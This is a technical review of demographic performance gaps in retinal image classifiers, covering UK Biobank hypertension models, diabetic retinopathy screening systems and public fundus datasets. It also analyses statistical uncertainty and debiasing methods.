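High blood pressure changes the vessels of the retina, so a model can partly detect it from a fundus photograph. *On Biases in a UK Biobank-based Retinal Image Classification Model* (Alloula, Mustafa and colleagues, 2024) used this task to look for gaps and their causes. The dataset had 80,966 right-eye photographs from 78,346 people. Participants counted as hypertensive if they took blood pressure medication or had a reading of at least 130 systolic or 80 diastolic, with readings adjusted upward for those on medication. By that broad definition, about three-quarters of them had hypertension.

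The model's overall AUC was 0.71. The gaps between the best and worst groups were:

| Grouping | AUC gap | Sensitivity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.150 | 33 |
| Assessment centre | 0.104 | 15 |
| Alcohol consumption | 0.067 | 12 |
| Sex | 0.033 | 7 |
| Body-mass index | 0.033 | 7 |
| Self-reported ethnicity | 0.029 | 11 |
| Deprivation | 0.015 | 2 |

The gap between centres surprised the researchers, because every centre used the same type of scanner and followed the same protocol.

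The model missed fewer cases of hypertension in older people but produced more false positives. It missed about 36% of people with hypertension in the youngest band (40 to 50) and 3% of those over 70. Among people without hypertension, it flagged 37% of the youngest band and 96% of those over 70, so it classified nearly everyone over 70 as hypertensive. The published accuracy figures imply that roughly 60% of the youngest band and 85% of the over-70s had hypertension. Given that difference, a well-calibrated model with one threshold would also miss fewer cases and produce more false positives in the older group, so the sensitivity gap is weak evidence of a shortcut.

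The AUC gap needs a different explanation.

### One centre behind two gaps

Alloula and colleagues' appendix gives results for each age band at each of the six centres, which they labelled a to f:

| Age | AUC, centre f | AUC, other centres | False positive rate, centre f | False positive rate, other centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–50 | 0.619 | 0.684–0.740 | 63% | 27–37% |
| 50–60 | 0.621 | 0.687–0.717 | 73% | 47–53% |
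| 60–70 | 0.638 | 0.638–0.729 | 86% | 59–76% |
| Over 70 | 0.550 | None listed | 96% | None listed |

The appendix lists people over 70 only at centre f, which has the lowest AUC, so the age gap and the centre gap overlap. At the other five centres, the average AUC fell only from 0.72 in the youngest band to 0.68 among people aged 60 to 70.

Even the low AUC for people over 70 may be partly due to chance. This group supplied 2.5% of the images, or about 200 in the test set, and only about 30 of those would come from people without hypertension. With so few, an AUC of 0.55 has a margin of error of about 0.11, so the model may rank people over 70 no worse than younger people at the same centre.

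### Six possible causes

Alloula and colleagues first tested whether the centres' results differed because they saw different people. Centre f had the lowest AUC whichever characteristic they held constant, though it tied with centre b among people aged 60 to 70. So its mix of ages and sexes doesn't explain its poor results. The gaps by age and sex also persisted in such comparisons.

The researchers then graded every photograph with AutoMorph, a program that analyses retinal images, and found that image quality didn't explain the gaps either. Blur is therefore an unlikely cause, but differences in colour or brightness that leave a picture readable could still be responsible.

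Prevalence could contribute to the gaps by age and sex, since hypertension was more common in older people and in men. It can't explain the centre gap, because 76% of the images from centre f came from people with hypertension, within the range of 69% to 80% at the other centres. Imbalance in the training data could help explain only the age gap. The centres and sexes were evenly represented, but there were few images from people over 70, perhaps too few for the model to learn to classify them well.

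The fifth possibility was that the model had learned every group's training images equally well but generalised worse to new images from some groups. The AUC gap between centres was 0.032 larger on test images than on training images, compared with increases of 0.009 for sex and 0.004 for age. The centre gap on test images was 0.104, so about 0.07 of it was already present on the training images, and uneven generalisation accounts for less than a third of it.

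Finally, Alloula and colleagues examined the model's internal features. Images from centre f had a clearly different distribution from the rest, and none of the recorded variables explained the difference. As they acknowledge, this doesn't prove that the model uses it.

An acquisition artefact would fit that last result best. UK Biobank recruited people aged 40 to 69, so those over 70 were presumably attending a later visit. The image dates would show whether centre f took most of its photographs years after the other centres. If it did, staff or camera settings may have changed in the meantime.

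But an artefact alone wouldn't make hypertension harder to detect, and none of the six checks concerned the labels. If staff at centre f measured blood pressure less accurately, the AUC there would be lower on both training and test images. Poor labels could also explain the extra false alarms. A model that can identify the centre but not which of its patients have hypertension would give them all scores near the centre's average, which is high because most people there have hypertension. Researchers could check the labels by comparing repeated blood-pressure readings from each centre.

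### Eight attempts at repair

Alloula and colleagues then tried eight methods for narrowing the gaps. The table gives the result for the worst-off group:

| Method | What it does | Lowest AUC, age | Lowest sensitivity, age | Lowest AUC, centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Ignores groups | 0.550 | 64% | 0.642 |
| DomainInd | Gives each group its own final layer | 0.602 | 74% | 0.646 |
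| Recalibration | Gives each group its own threshold | 0.550 | 77% | 0.642 |
| SWAD | Averages the model's weights during training | 0.571 | 65% | 0.650 |
| Resampling | Balances the groups | 0.497 | 69% | 0.645 |
| ReSWAD | Combines resampling with SWAD | 0.496 | 66% | 0.641 |
| GroupDRO | Gives more weight to the worst-off group | 0.472 | 66% | 0.637 |
| ODR | Separates group features from disease features | 0.507 | 70% | 0.626 |
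| LNL | Trains the model not to reveal the group | 0.521 | 65% | 0.584 |

Only DomainInd clearly helped the worst-off age group, though it slightly lowered overall performance. No method improved performance much at centre f, where Alloula and colleagues suggest the model may already have reached the best performance possible.

ODR and LNL, the two methods that remove or isolate group information, both lowered the worst AUC for age and for centre. They should have helped if the model had relied on a harmful shortcut. DomainInd, which explicitly uses the patient's group, did best by age. These results are evidence against a demographic shortcut as the main cause of the age gap, but the evidence is weak because the worst AUC for age depends on so few people without hypertension.

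LNL narrowed the AUC gap between centres from 0.104 to 0.089, but only because AUC fell more at the best centre (from 0.746 to 0.673) than at the worst (from 0.642 to 0.584).

Recalibrating with a separate threshold for each age group cut the sensitivity gap from 33 to 22 points without changing the model, which suggests that the choice of threshold explains part of the gap. Separate thresholds don't make the model better at distinguishing people who have the condition from people who don't, so a clinic would find more cases in younger people but also get more false alarms.

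### Retinopathy in different ethnic groups

Two studies from Tübingen compared ethnic groups in photographs from EyePACS, a US screening network. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) trained a model on 78,126 images and tested it on 26,150. They counted retinopathy as referable if its severity was at least 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. The model's sensitivity for referable cases was 66% in both women and men, but ranged from 50% to 79% across ethnic groups.

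Djoumessi and Berens (2026), in *Beyond Predictive Fairness*, trained a similar network on a selection of good-quality images to detect retinopathy of any severity. The last two columns describe their data:

| Group | Sensitivity, referable (Koch) | Sensitivity, any (Djoumessi) | AUC, any (Djoumessi) | Have retinopathy | Mild, among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 79% | 77% | 0.92 | 45.5% | 31% |
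| Latin American | 66% | 57% | 0.85 | 21.9% | 49% |
| African descent | 63% | 64% | 0.88 | 29.4% | 50% |
| Asian | 60% | 68% | 0.90 | 16.5% | 49% |
| White | 54% | 54% | 0.83 | 18.1% | 46% |
| Native American | 50% | – | – | – | – |

The lowest figure is the least certain because Koch and colleagues had only 261 test images from Native American patients, and their published rates imply that about 45 of those showed referable disease. The margin of error is about 15 points, without accounting for patients in the dataset having four images each on average. Lotfinia and colleagues cite earlier work showing that researchers find too many differences when their statistical tests treat images of one patient as independent. Developers have tested few retinopathy systems on Indigenous patients, so this test is worth repeating with a larger group.

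The difference between Indian and white patients is too large to be chance. It is also the reverse of what underrepresentation would cause, because white patients outnumber Indian patients in the training data by more than two to one.

Severity explains some of the 23-point gap in sensitivity between Indian and white patients. The mild stage of retinopathy is the hardest to see, and it accounts for only 31% of Indian patients' images with retinopathy, compared with 46% of white patients'. But even if the model detected every case beyond the mild stage and no mild ones, its sensitivity would be 69% for Indian patients and 54% for white patients, a gap of 15 points. The mix of mild and more advanced cases therefore can't be the whole cause, and it probably contributes much less than 15 points.

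Prevalence could add to the gap, since almost half of the images from Indian patients show retinopathy and a model might learn to give them higher scores. The model raised slightly more false alarms for these patients, with a specificity of 94% against 97%. However, a uniform shift in scores wouldn't raise AUC within the group. Sensitivity was also higher for Asian patients than for white patients in both studies, although Djoumessi and Berens found the disease slightly less common in Asian patients.

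Poor photographs are an unlikely cause. Koch and colleagues found that sensitivity was 66% or 67% at each of three grades of image quality. It varied more with whether patients had another eye disease, at 82% for those who did and 58% for the rest. If patients with another eye disease are more common in some ethnic groups, or have more advanced retinopathy, they could widen the gap. Neither study tested this or checked whether the groups had attended different clinics with different cameras.

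### Does the model look at the same places?

Djoumessi and Berens tested whether their model relied on different parts of the retina in different groups. For each correctly classified image, they used two methods to make heat maps of the regions that most affected the result. They then averaged the maps within each ethnic group and scored how similar the averages were, with 1 meaning identical.

The averages were very similar, scoring 0.89 to 0.92 with one method and 0.85 to 0.88 with the other. They stayed similar among patients at the same stage of disease, though less so for mild retinopathy (0.79 to 0.87 with the first method). Djoumessi and Berens conclude that the model uses broadly similar visual evidence in every group despite the differences in sensitivity.

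This is weak evidence against a shortcut. The maps divide the photograph into a grid of 16 by 16 squares, and averaging hides much of the variation between patients. Individual maps scored only 0.53 to 0.57 against their own group's average. Two models could also rely on the same region for different reasons, because pigment colours the whole back of the eye, including the places where lesions appear.

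The comparison also leaves out every patient whose disease the model missed, and those patients make up the gap. The next step would be to compare maps for missed cases, or to change the pigmentation of a photograph while keeping its lesions and see whether the score changes. No published study appears to have done the second test for retinopathy.

### Eight commercial systems on the same photographs

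The largest test comes from the English screening programme for people with diabetes. In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025) invited 25 companies to submit software, and eight agreed. The team ran all eight systems on 1.2 million images that the companies had not used for training, from about 200,000 screening visits in North East London. About 32% of the visits were by white patients, 39% by South Asian patients and 17% by Black patients. The team treated the final human grade as the correct answer.

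The table gives sensitivity for referable disease and the share of patients without referable disease whom each system flagged, leaving out cases that human graders judged unreadable from the sensitivity figures:

| System | Sensitivity, white / Black | Flagged without referable disease, white / Black | Sensitivity, under 30 / 75 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRISTi | 91.0% / 83.9% | 54.4% / 37.8% | 79.4% / 88.9% |
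| EyeArt | 97.8% / 98.5% | 35.8% / 48.1% | 99.2% / 97.5% |
| Eyecheckup | 96.4% / 94.2% | 62.4% / 56.7% | 97.3% / 93.7% |
| MONA | 82.5% / 84.0% | 10.0% / 16.3% | 90.2% / 76.2% |
| NEC | 99.1% / 98.2% | 70.5% / 69.3% | 99.8% / 97.9% |
| OphtAI | 92.4% / 87.4% | 25.2% / 26.7% | 97.3% / 85.2% |
| Remidio | 87.8% / 85.3% | 17.2% / 21.8% | 92.3% / 82.2% |
| Retmarker | 87.6% / 80.3% | 32.5% / 23.6% | 89.8% / 81.9% |

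Every system graded the same photographs, so a gap that nearly all of them share probably comes from the patients, the photographs or the human grades. If a gap changes direction between systems, it must come at least partly from the software.

The gaps between white and Black patients mostly trade one type of error for the other. DRISTi and Retmarker flagged a smaller share of Black patients than white patients, whether or not they had referable disease, while EyeArt and MONA flagged a larger share. The scores of these four systems seem to be shifted in one group relative to the other, which could result from a demographic shortcut or from differences in how each system reacts to a darker retina. Only OphtAI and Remidio had both lower sensitivity and lower specificity for Black patients, which a shifted score can't explain by itself.

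Seven of the eight systems detected a smaller share of referable cases in patients aged 75 and over than in those under 30, and six of those seven also flagged a larger share of older patients without referable disease. In records from two London programmes, first-stage human graders also did worse with older patients, referring 99.4% of patients under 30 with active proliferative retinopathy, the most dangerous stage, but only 91.7% of those aged 75 and over. Rudnicka and colleagues mention that cataracts can obscure the retina in older adults. Poor visibility is therefore a better explanation than a shortcut for most of the age gap, though the graders could see each patient's age and may have taken it into account.

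DRISTi is the exception, with higher sensitivity in the oldest patients. It also flagged 66% of the oldest patients without referable disease, compared with 27% of those under 30, so it seems to give older eyes higher scores whether or not they have referable disease.

Sensitivity varied least between groups for more advanced retinopathy, where patients are in the most immediate danger of losing their sight. The variation there was usually under 2 points and at most 7. About three-quarters of the referable cases were mild retinopathy with maculopathy, damage near the centre of the retina. For these cases, a system's sensitivity typically varied by less than 5 points between groups, but by up to 16 points between age groups. The age gap persists among patients with the same grade, so a different mix of grades isn't its only cause.

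These results also make the gap on ODIR look unusual. The largest difference between the youngest and oldest patients in London was 14 points, for the MONA system, even though the London age groups were further apart than those of Yang and colleagues. The two studies used different labels, and the companies probably had much more training data than ODIR provides.

Rudnicka and colleagues compared finished products without varying how strongly each system encoded age or ethnicity, so their study can't show whether any system uses a shortcut. The companies could run shortcut testing on their own models.

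### When the threshold is the likely cause

*Artificial Intelligence Software for Diabetic Eye Screening* (2023) shows a gap between ethnic groups that depends on the threshold. The software had a higher AUC for white patients (0.964) than for Asian (0.953) or African (0.948) patients. But at a fixed threshold intended to give 90% sensitivity, it found only 84% of referable cases in white patients, compared with 92% in Latin American patients. Lowering the threshold for everyone would catch more of the missed cases but cause more false alarms.

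The same software found 82.5% of referable cases in patients aged 65 and over, while its sensitivity exceeded 90% on average in most other age groups. It showed no age differences for diabetic macular edema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. If cataracts blurred the whole photograph, they would probably make this swelling harder to detect too, unless its signs are easier to see. Comparing patients with and without cataracts would help show whether cataracts explain the age gap.

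### Small gaps and small samples

Moya-Sánchez, Sánchez-Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Validation of a Responsible Artificial Intelligence-based System for the Referral*, report almost no difference in sensitivity by age or sex. They tested their system, RAIS-DR, on 1,046 patients at three clinics in the Mexican state of Jalisco. They also found it referred nearly equal shares of each group, with ratios between 0.98 and 1.03. That measure doesn't count errors, so a system could refer equal shares while missing more of the ill patients in one group.

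Only 54 patients had referable disease. About two-thirds of all patients were women, so perhaps 35 of the 54 were women and 19 were men. With a sensitivity of 90%, the margin of error for the difference between the sexes would be 17 percentage points. The system also counted only severe and proliferative retinopathy as referable, and the London results suggest that gaps are smallest for advanced disease. A small gap in Jalisco therefore doesn't rule out a larger one among patients with milder retinopathy.

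The sex gaps, though, are also small in much larger samples. Koch and colleagues found identical sensitivity in women and men on 26,000 images. Networks can recognise sex from fundus photographs, and Yang and colleagues' models encoded it on ODIR. If Koch and colleagues' model also encoded sex, that did not make it miss more referable disease in one sex than in the other.

A foundation model pre-trained on a large collection of retinal images can have smaller AUC gaps by age and sex than a network trained only on labelled images. But the gaps can widen when developers have few labelled images to adapt the model with. Clinics with little data of their own have the most to gain from pre-training but also face this risk, so they should check the results for each age group and sex before relying on such a model.

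## What ODIR and other public fundus datasets can test

ODIR (Ocular Disease Intelligent Recognition) is the only eye dataset that Yang and colleagues used. A 15% test set from it would include about 170 people with retinopathy, and probably few of them would be young. That may be enough to show that a model does worse on one age group than another, but the size of the gap would be very uncertain.

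### Where the photographs come from

In *A Benchmark of Ocular Disease Intelligent Recognition*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) describe building ODIR from a private collection of more than 1.6 million images from 487 hospitals in 26 Chinese provinces. After removing duplicates and poor images, they selected 10,000 photographs, one of each eye of 5,000 patients. They chose the mix of diseases, so the share of patients with retinopathy (32%) doesn't reflect how common it is in any clinic.

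Each patient has one or more of eight labels: normal, diabetic retinopathy, glaucoma, cataract, age-related macular degeneration, hypertension, myopia and "other". The records also give the patient's age and sex, but not race, and a doctor's diagnostic keywords for each eye. The organisers of ODIR-2019, the contest for which the data were released, say the hospitals used various cameras, including Canon, Zeiss and Kowa models. If some hospitals see older patients than others, a network could partly infer age from the camera.

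Anyone can download the images from Baidu Drive or Google Drive through the *OIA ODIR* page. Most researchers use the 7,000 images from the 3,500 training patients, as *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023) describes. Yang and colleagues dropped patients under 18 or over 80 because there were so few, so their 6,800 images are probably the remainder of this set.

### Labels for patients and photographs of eyes

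ODIR's eight labels describe the patient, but a classifier usually processes one eye at a time. Li and colleagues give the example of a patient whose left eye is normal and whose right eye has both macular degeneration and retinopathy. Copying the patient's labels to both photographs would train the model to classify the normal eye as diseased.

About a third of ODIR patients with a disease label appear to have one normal eye and one diseased eye. *Learning from few examples* (2022), which predicted sex from ODIR photographs, kept only the normal eyes and found 3,098 images from 1,959 people. The 1,138 training patients labeled "normal" account for 2,276 of those images, two each. The other 822 images must come from about 821 people with one normal and one diseased eye.

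In *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models*, Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2026) copied the patient's retinopathy label to both eyes. Their best model had an AUC of 0.758 on ODIR, while the best on APTOS, an outside retinopathy dataset, had 0.920. Models usually do worse on outside data. The wrong labels created by copying may explain part of this reversal. The task on ODIR is also harder, because many of its patients without retinopathy have other eye diseases.

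Copying a patient's label to both eyes can also create a false age gap. Suppose a model detects 90% of eyes with retinopathy and never flags a normal eye. If 40% of young patients with retinopathy have it in only one eye, a fifth of their photographs will have the wrong label, and the model's FNR will appear to be 28%. If only 10% of older patients with retinopathy have it in one eye, the FNR for them will appear to be 14.5%. The true FNR is 10% in both groups. Researchers can avoid this error by labelling each eye from its own keywords.

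Readers assigned the labels from both photographs "and additionally patient age", according to the ODIR-2019 organisers, and the keywords may not solve this problem. If a reader interprets a faint mark as retinopathy in a 70-year-old but as harmless in a 30-year-old, a model will need to use age to imitate that reader, and doing so will raise its score on the test labels. The organisers also call the label "diabetes", while Li and colleagues call it diabetic retinopathy. A diabetic patient with healthy retinas would fit only the first.

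Even experts can misread images of young eyes. Tan-Torres, Praveen and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Diabetic Retinopathy*, note that younger retinas often have a prominent sheen, which can look like the bright deposits and spots of retinopathy. If an expert labeled a healthy eye as diseased because of this sheen, a model that correctly called it healthy would be scored as having missed a case.

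Researchers also need to check which version of the labels they have. The annotation file in one public copy, *Ocular Disease Intelligent Recognition ODIR-5K*, is marked "(Updated)_V2", so studies may have used different versions.

### How uncertain is the 43-point gap?

Li and colleagues count 1,130 patients with retinopathy among the 3,500 in the training set, so a 15% test set would have about 170. They don't report how many of these patients are in each age group. If the youngest group had only 100 photographs (the minimum Yang and colleagues report) from 50 people, and retinopathy were as common among them as in the whole dataset, about 16 of them would have it. The true number is probably lower, since retinopathy is rarer in young people.

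A made-up example shows what such small numbers mean. Suppose the model misses 6 of 10 young patients with retinopathy. The Wilson interval, which suits small samples, gives the range of miss rates that fit this result:

( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the observed FNR, n is the number of patients with retinopathy, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.6 and n = 10, the interval runs from 31% to 83%.

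Suppose the model also misses 12 of 70 older patients, or 17%. The observed gap is then 43 percentage points, as in the published result. Combining the Wilson intervals of the two groups gives an interval for the gap:

| Young patients with retinopathy | Missed | Interval for their FNR | Interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 23% to 88% | 4 to 72 points |
| 10 | 6 | 31% to 83% | 12 to 67 points |
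| 20 | 12 | 39% to 78% | 19 to 62 points |

All three intervals exclude zero, so a gap this large is unlikely to be pure chance, even with very few young patients. But the true gap could be close to the 14-point gap between the youngest and oldest patients for one commercial system in London, or several times as large. Yang and colleagues' error bars don't narrow this range, because they show only how much the result varied over three training runs.

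The 3-point gap between women and men is also uncertain. If half of the 170 patients were women and the FNR were about 20%, the gap's margin of error would be 12 points.

Testing on all 1,130 patients through cross-validation would give more precise estimates of both gaps. The margin of error for the sex gap would be about 5 points. If young patients made up the same share of cases as in the middle row of the table, there would be about 66 young cases, and the interval for the age gap would shrink to roughly 31 to 55 points. Anyone with the annotation file could count the cases in each age band and recalculate the interval without assuming that share.

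### Two eyes per patient

The table gives the number of patients, although studies often count photographs instead. A person's two eyes have the same age and history of diabetes and are usually photographed with the same camera, so a model that misses retinopathy in one eye is more likely to miss it in the other.

If each patient supplies two photographs, and the correlation between the model's errors in the two eyes is r, then n photographs are equivalent to only n / (1 + r) independent ones. Twenty photographs of ten young patients are equivalent to about 13 if r is 0.5, and to only 10 if the model is always either right on both of a patient's eyes or wrong on both. A researcher who treated all 20 as independent would report the interval in the bottom row of the table, when the one in the middle row might be correct.

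Some versions of the data make this worse. Verma and colleagues' file had 6,392 rows for 3,358 patients, and they took a left and a right photograph from each row, giving 12,784 photographs. But 3,358 people have only 6,716 eyes, so most photographs must appear twice. They kept all of a patient's images in the same part of the data, so the repeats don't leak from training into testing, but the test set still looks almost twice as large as it is.

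### When one age group has milder disease

Li and colleagues merged the four stages of retinopathy into one label, so a model could miss more cases in younger patients if their disease is milder, as in the earlier skin-cancer example. Suppose a model finds 40% of mild cases and 95% of later-stage cases in both age groups. If 80% of the younger patients' cases are mild but only 20% of the older patients' are, the model will find 51% of cases in the younger group and 84% in the older group, a gap of 33 points.

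To compare patients at the same stage, researchers could have an eye doctor regrade the photographs, a modest job for 1,130 patients. If the doctor didn't know the patients' ages, this would also remove the problem with how the readers assigned the labels.

Other eye diseases also complicate the comparison. About a third of the rows with retinopathy in Verma and colleagues' file also have a label for another eye condition. Cataract and macular degeneration mostly affect older people, so retinopathy in the older group will more often appear alongside other damage or behind a cloudy lens. ODIR labels cataracts, so researchers can check whether the model misses retinopathy more often in older patients with cataracts. But only 212 training patients have that label, and fewer will also have retinopathy.

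### Race and new sites

ODIR can't show whether a model works equally well for different races, since it doesn't record race and all its hospitals are in China.

ODIR alone also can't show whether a repair still works at a new site. That requires a second dataset with the same kind of image, the same diagnosis and the same patient attributes, the conditions Zong and colleagues set for their own external tests. Of their ten datasets, only two chest X-ray collections and two brain scan collections met these conditions. Yang and colleagues ran their external fairness tests only on chest X-rays. Verma and colleagues tested ODIR models on photographs from elsewhere but didn't report results by age or sex.

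The closest attempt for eyes uses glaucoma. *FairEnc* (Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu, 2026) trained models on Harvard-FairVLMed, a set of 10,000 American images, and then used FairFundus, a set of 1,158 photographs from Egypt. The American images come from a scanning laser ophthalmoscope, which sweeps a laser across the retina to form a picture. They differ so much from colour photographs that the researchers had to train a new final layer on the Egyptian data. The experiment therefore shows how well a model's features can be adapted to a new site, which is easier than using the model there unchanged.

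BRSET, a Brazilian dataset, is a better dataset to pair with ODIR. It also has colour photographs, retinopathy labels, ages and sexes. *Does Data-Efficient Generalization Exacerbate Bias in Foundation Models?* (2024) reports that 6.4% of BRSET's 8,524 patients have retinopathy, or about 545 people. If the proportion of men and women among these cases is the same as in that study's balanced sample, the margin of error for a sex gap in FNR would be about 7 percentage points at an FNR of 20%.

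The evidence would again be weakest for young patients. In the balanced sample, 57% of the data come from people aged 51 to 75. *LMOD+* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) built test groups from BRSET using only the age bands 40 to 60 and over 60. A test with the same bands would leave out young adults, one of the two groups compared in ODIR's 43-point gap.

No published study appears to have trained a retinopathy model on one of these two datasets, removed age or sex information and then measured the gap on the other. Both datasets are available, so the main work would be matching their definitions of retinopathy.

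### Other eye datasets

| Dataset | Images | Diagnosis | Groups recorded | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIR | 7,000 photographs in the training set | Eight labels | Age, sex | Open download |
| PAPILA | 420 photographs in Zong and colleagues' version | Glaucoma | Age, sex | Open download |
| EyePACS with ethnicity | 90,595 good-quality photographs | Retinopathy, five grades | Ethnicity, sex | From EyePACS |
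| BRSET | 16,266 photographs | Retinopathy and others | Age, sex, nationality | Registration and training |
| Harvard-FairVision | Laser images and cross-sectional scans of 30,000 people | Retinopathy, glaucoma, macular degeneration | Age, sex, race, ethnicity | Non-commercial licence |
| FairFundus | 1,158 photographs | Glaucoma | Age, sex | Private |
| AI-READI | Photographs and several kinds of scan | Type 2 diabetes and eye findings | Age, sex, race, ethnicity | Partly restricted |
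| UK Biobank | 80,966 right-eye photographs in Alloula and colleagues' study | Blood pressure and health records | Age, sex, ethnicity, centre | Application and fee |

PAPILA results are the easiest of these to misread because the dataset has so few glaucoma cases. Zong and colleagues found an AUC gap of about 25 points between age groups, but only 87 of the 420 photographs show glaucoma, so a 20% test set would have about 17. If 5 of those and 30 healthy photographs came from people under 60, and the rest from older people, the margin of error for the gap would be about 29 points at an AUC of 0.8, which is larger than the gap itself. The real margin would be wider because the photographs are pairs of eyes from the same people.

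EyePACS is much better for comparing ethnic groups. Djoumessi and Berens list 1,724 photographs with retinopathy from white patients, 1,519 from Indian patients, 1,500 from patients of African descent and 660 from Asian patients. In a 15% test set, the margin of error for the difference between white and Indian patients would be about 7 points at an FNR of 20%. The margin would double if each patient had four photographs and the model got either all four right or all four wrong. EyePACS also records retinopathy grade, so researchers can separate severity from ethnicity, which ODIR's labels don't allow. However, only 4 of the Asian patients' photographs show grade 3 disease and 21 show grade 4, too few to compare advanced disease. The version of EyePACS on Kaggle, a website for data contests, has no ethnicity data.

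The Harvard group offers FairVision, with 10,000 people for each of three eye diseases, under a licence that forbids commercial use and the sharing of altered versions. Unlike ODIR, it records race, so researchers can use it to test questions about race. But its images are taken with a laser, and results from them may not apply to colour photographs. Pigment affects the two kinds of image differently, so race could be easier for a network to recognise in one than in the other.

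AI-READI is an American project that recruits people with and without type 2 diabetes and aims for balanced numbers across racial and ethnic groups. Balance makes small groups easier to study. But the project keeps sex, race and ethnicity in a restricted part of the data, so researchers who use only the open part can't test fairness across any of the three.

The next table judges each dataset against the five claims of the shortcut explanation, by the same standard as the table of skin datasets.

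| Dataset | Gap exists | Group encoded | Predictions use it | Use causes gap | Removal helps, also elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIR | Yes for sex, only large gaps for age | Yes | Yes | Weakly, without new grades | At home; BRSET could be the new site |
| PAPILA | Only very large gaps | Weakly | With models trained elsewhere | No | No |
| EyePACS with ethnicity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, at the same grade | At home |
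| BRSET | Yes for sex, poorly for young adults | Yes | Yes | Weakly | At home, or as a new site for ODIR |
| Harvard-FairVision | Yes, including race | Yes | Yes | Partly | At home, for the same kinds of scan |
| FairFundus | Only large gaps | Weakly | With models trained elsewhere | No | As a small new site, for its owners |
| AI-READI | Depends on the number of cases | Yes | Yes | Weakly | As a new site, with restricted access |
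| UK Biobank | Yes, for high blood pressure | Yes | Yes | Partly | Between its own centres |

Researchers could train a model on data from five of the six UK Biobank assessment centres that Alloula and colleagues compared, then test it on the sixth. This is an easier test than moving to another country because the centres shared equipment and a protocol. A repair that failed at the sixth centre would be unlikely to work at an unfamiliar hospital.

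### Missing patient information

Most public eye datasets don't have enough information about patients for any of these tests. Around 2020, reviewers found 94 such datasets, with 507,724 images from 122,364 patients. Age, sex and ethnicity were poorly reported, even in summaries of whole datasets. Glaucoma, diabetic retinopathy and macular degeneration made up far more of the data than other eye diseases.

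Publishing totals for each group would show whether a dataset includes that group. But to measure a gap in a model's performance between groups, researchers need to know each patient's group and which photographs belong to the same person. To explain the gap, they would often also need the hospital, the camera and the stage of disease. Hospitals may hesitate to publish all of this, because a rare combination of details can identify someone. They could instead run researchers' models on their own data and share only the error counts for each group, as long as the groups are large enough to protect patients' privacy.

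## Whether removing group information makes skin and eye classifiers fairer

No published study appears to have removed information about age, sex or race from a skin or eye classifier and then found smaller gaps between groups when another clinic used the model unchanged. Even on images like those used in training, the results seem to conflict. Zong and colleagues found no training method that was significantly fairer than standard training, but Yang and colleagues found models with smaller gaps and almost the same AUC.

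### What each method changes

Suppose a tenth of a skin dataset comes from younger patients. Resampling repeats their images until both age groups appear equally often in training. This gives the younger group more weight but adds no new patients, so the model may just memorise the few younger patients in the dataset.

GroupDRO minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min_θ max_g R_g(θ)

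Here θ stands for the model's weights, and R_g is the average loss (a penalty for wrong predictions) in group g. Suppose a change to the model raises the loss for older patients from 0.30 to 0.35 and lowers it for younger patients from 0.50 to 0.40. With nine older patients for each younger one, the overall average loss rises from 0.32 to 0.355. The change is therefore worse by the standard of ordinary training but better by that of GroupDRO, because the worst group's loss falls.

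Adversarial removal trains two networks against each other. One predicts the patient's group from the diagnostic model's features, and training makes its loss, L_group, as small as possible. Meanwhile, training adjusts the diagnostic model to minimise

L_diagnosis − λ × L_group

Because of the minus sign, training favours features from which the group is hard to predict, and λ sets how much weight this gets relative to a correct diagnosis. If two groups are equally large and the features contain no group information, the group predictor's best option is to give each group a probability of 50% every time, which gives a loss of 0.69. But a high loss may also result from a poor group predictor, so researchers should check the result with a newly trained probe.

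Other methods use the patient's group explicitly. DomainInd shares most of the network between groups but gives each group its own final layer. Developers can also leave the model unchanged and set a separate threshold for each group. Both approaches require the clinic to know the patient's group, which is easy for age, but using race is harder to justify.

Each method suits a different cause:

| Method | Cause of the gap that it suits | How it can backfire |
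|---|---|---|
| Resampling | One group has little weight in training | The model memorises a few patients |
| GroupDRO | Low average loss hides a badly served group | If that group's images are harder or its labels wrong, the other groups get worse for little gain |
| Adversarial removal | Group and diagnosis have a link that won't hold in use | If the link is real, diagnosis gets worse |
| Separate final layers | The disease looks different in each group | Small groups have too few images for their own layer |
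| Separate thresholds | Prevalence differs | Groups with a lower threshold get more false alarms |

### No clear winner among eleven methods

Zong and colleagues trained over 7,000 models for their benchmark, MEDFAIR, using eleven methods and ten datasets. The methods were standard training, resampling, GroupDRO, DomainInd, five that remove group information or separate it from signs of disease, and two that aim to make models work well on unfamiliar data. Two of the datasets contain skin images (HAM10000 and Fitzpatrick17k), one contains fundus photographs (PAPILA) and one contains cross-sectional retinal scans. The others contain chest X-rays or scans of the heart, lungs or brain.

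For each dataset and attribute, the team ranked the methods by overall AUC, worst-group AUC and the AUC gap between the best and worst groups. They averaged the ranks and tested the differences. SWAD, which doesn't use group information, ranked first for overall and worst-group AUC, but no method was significantly better than standard training on any of the three measures.

The methods could still be useful. Ten datasets with up to three attributes each give about 20 comparisons. With eleven methods, the test that Zong and colleagues used then requires a difference of about 3.4 places in average rank. A method could be moderately better and still fail that test, especially when some of the rankings come from datasets as small as PAPILA.

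Zong and colleagues suggest that real datasets combine several causes of unfairness, while most methods address only one. For example, resampling can't correct wrong labels. That would also explain why a general method like SWAD ranked first.

### What the trade-off curves show

Yang and colleagues plotted each model's fairness gap against its AUC, then drew a curve through the smallest gaps achieved at each AUC. On ISIC, most models had a small gap and a good AUC, including those with standard training. Because standard training left almost no measured gap to close, the ISIC curve provides little evidence that any method works.

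On ODIR, methods for removing shortcuts narrowed a large age gap in false negative rate with little loss of AUC. But the curve doesn't show whether these models found more retinopathy in the age group with the higher rate or missed more in the other one.

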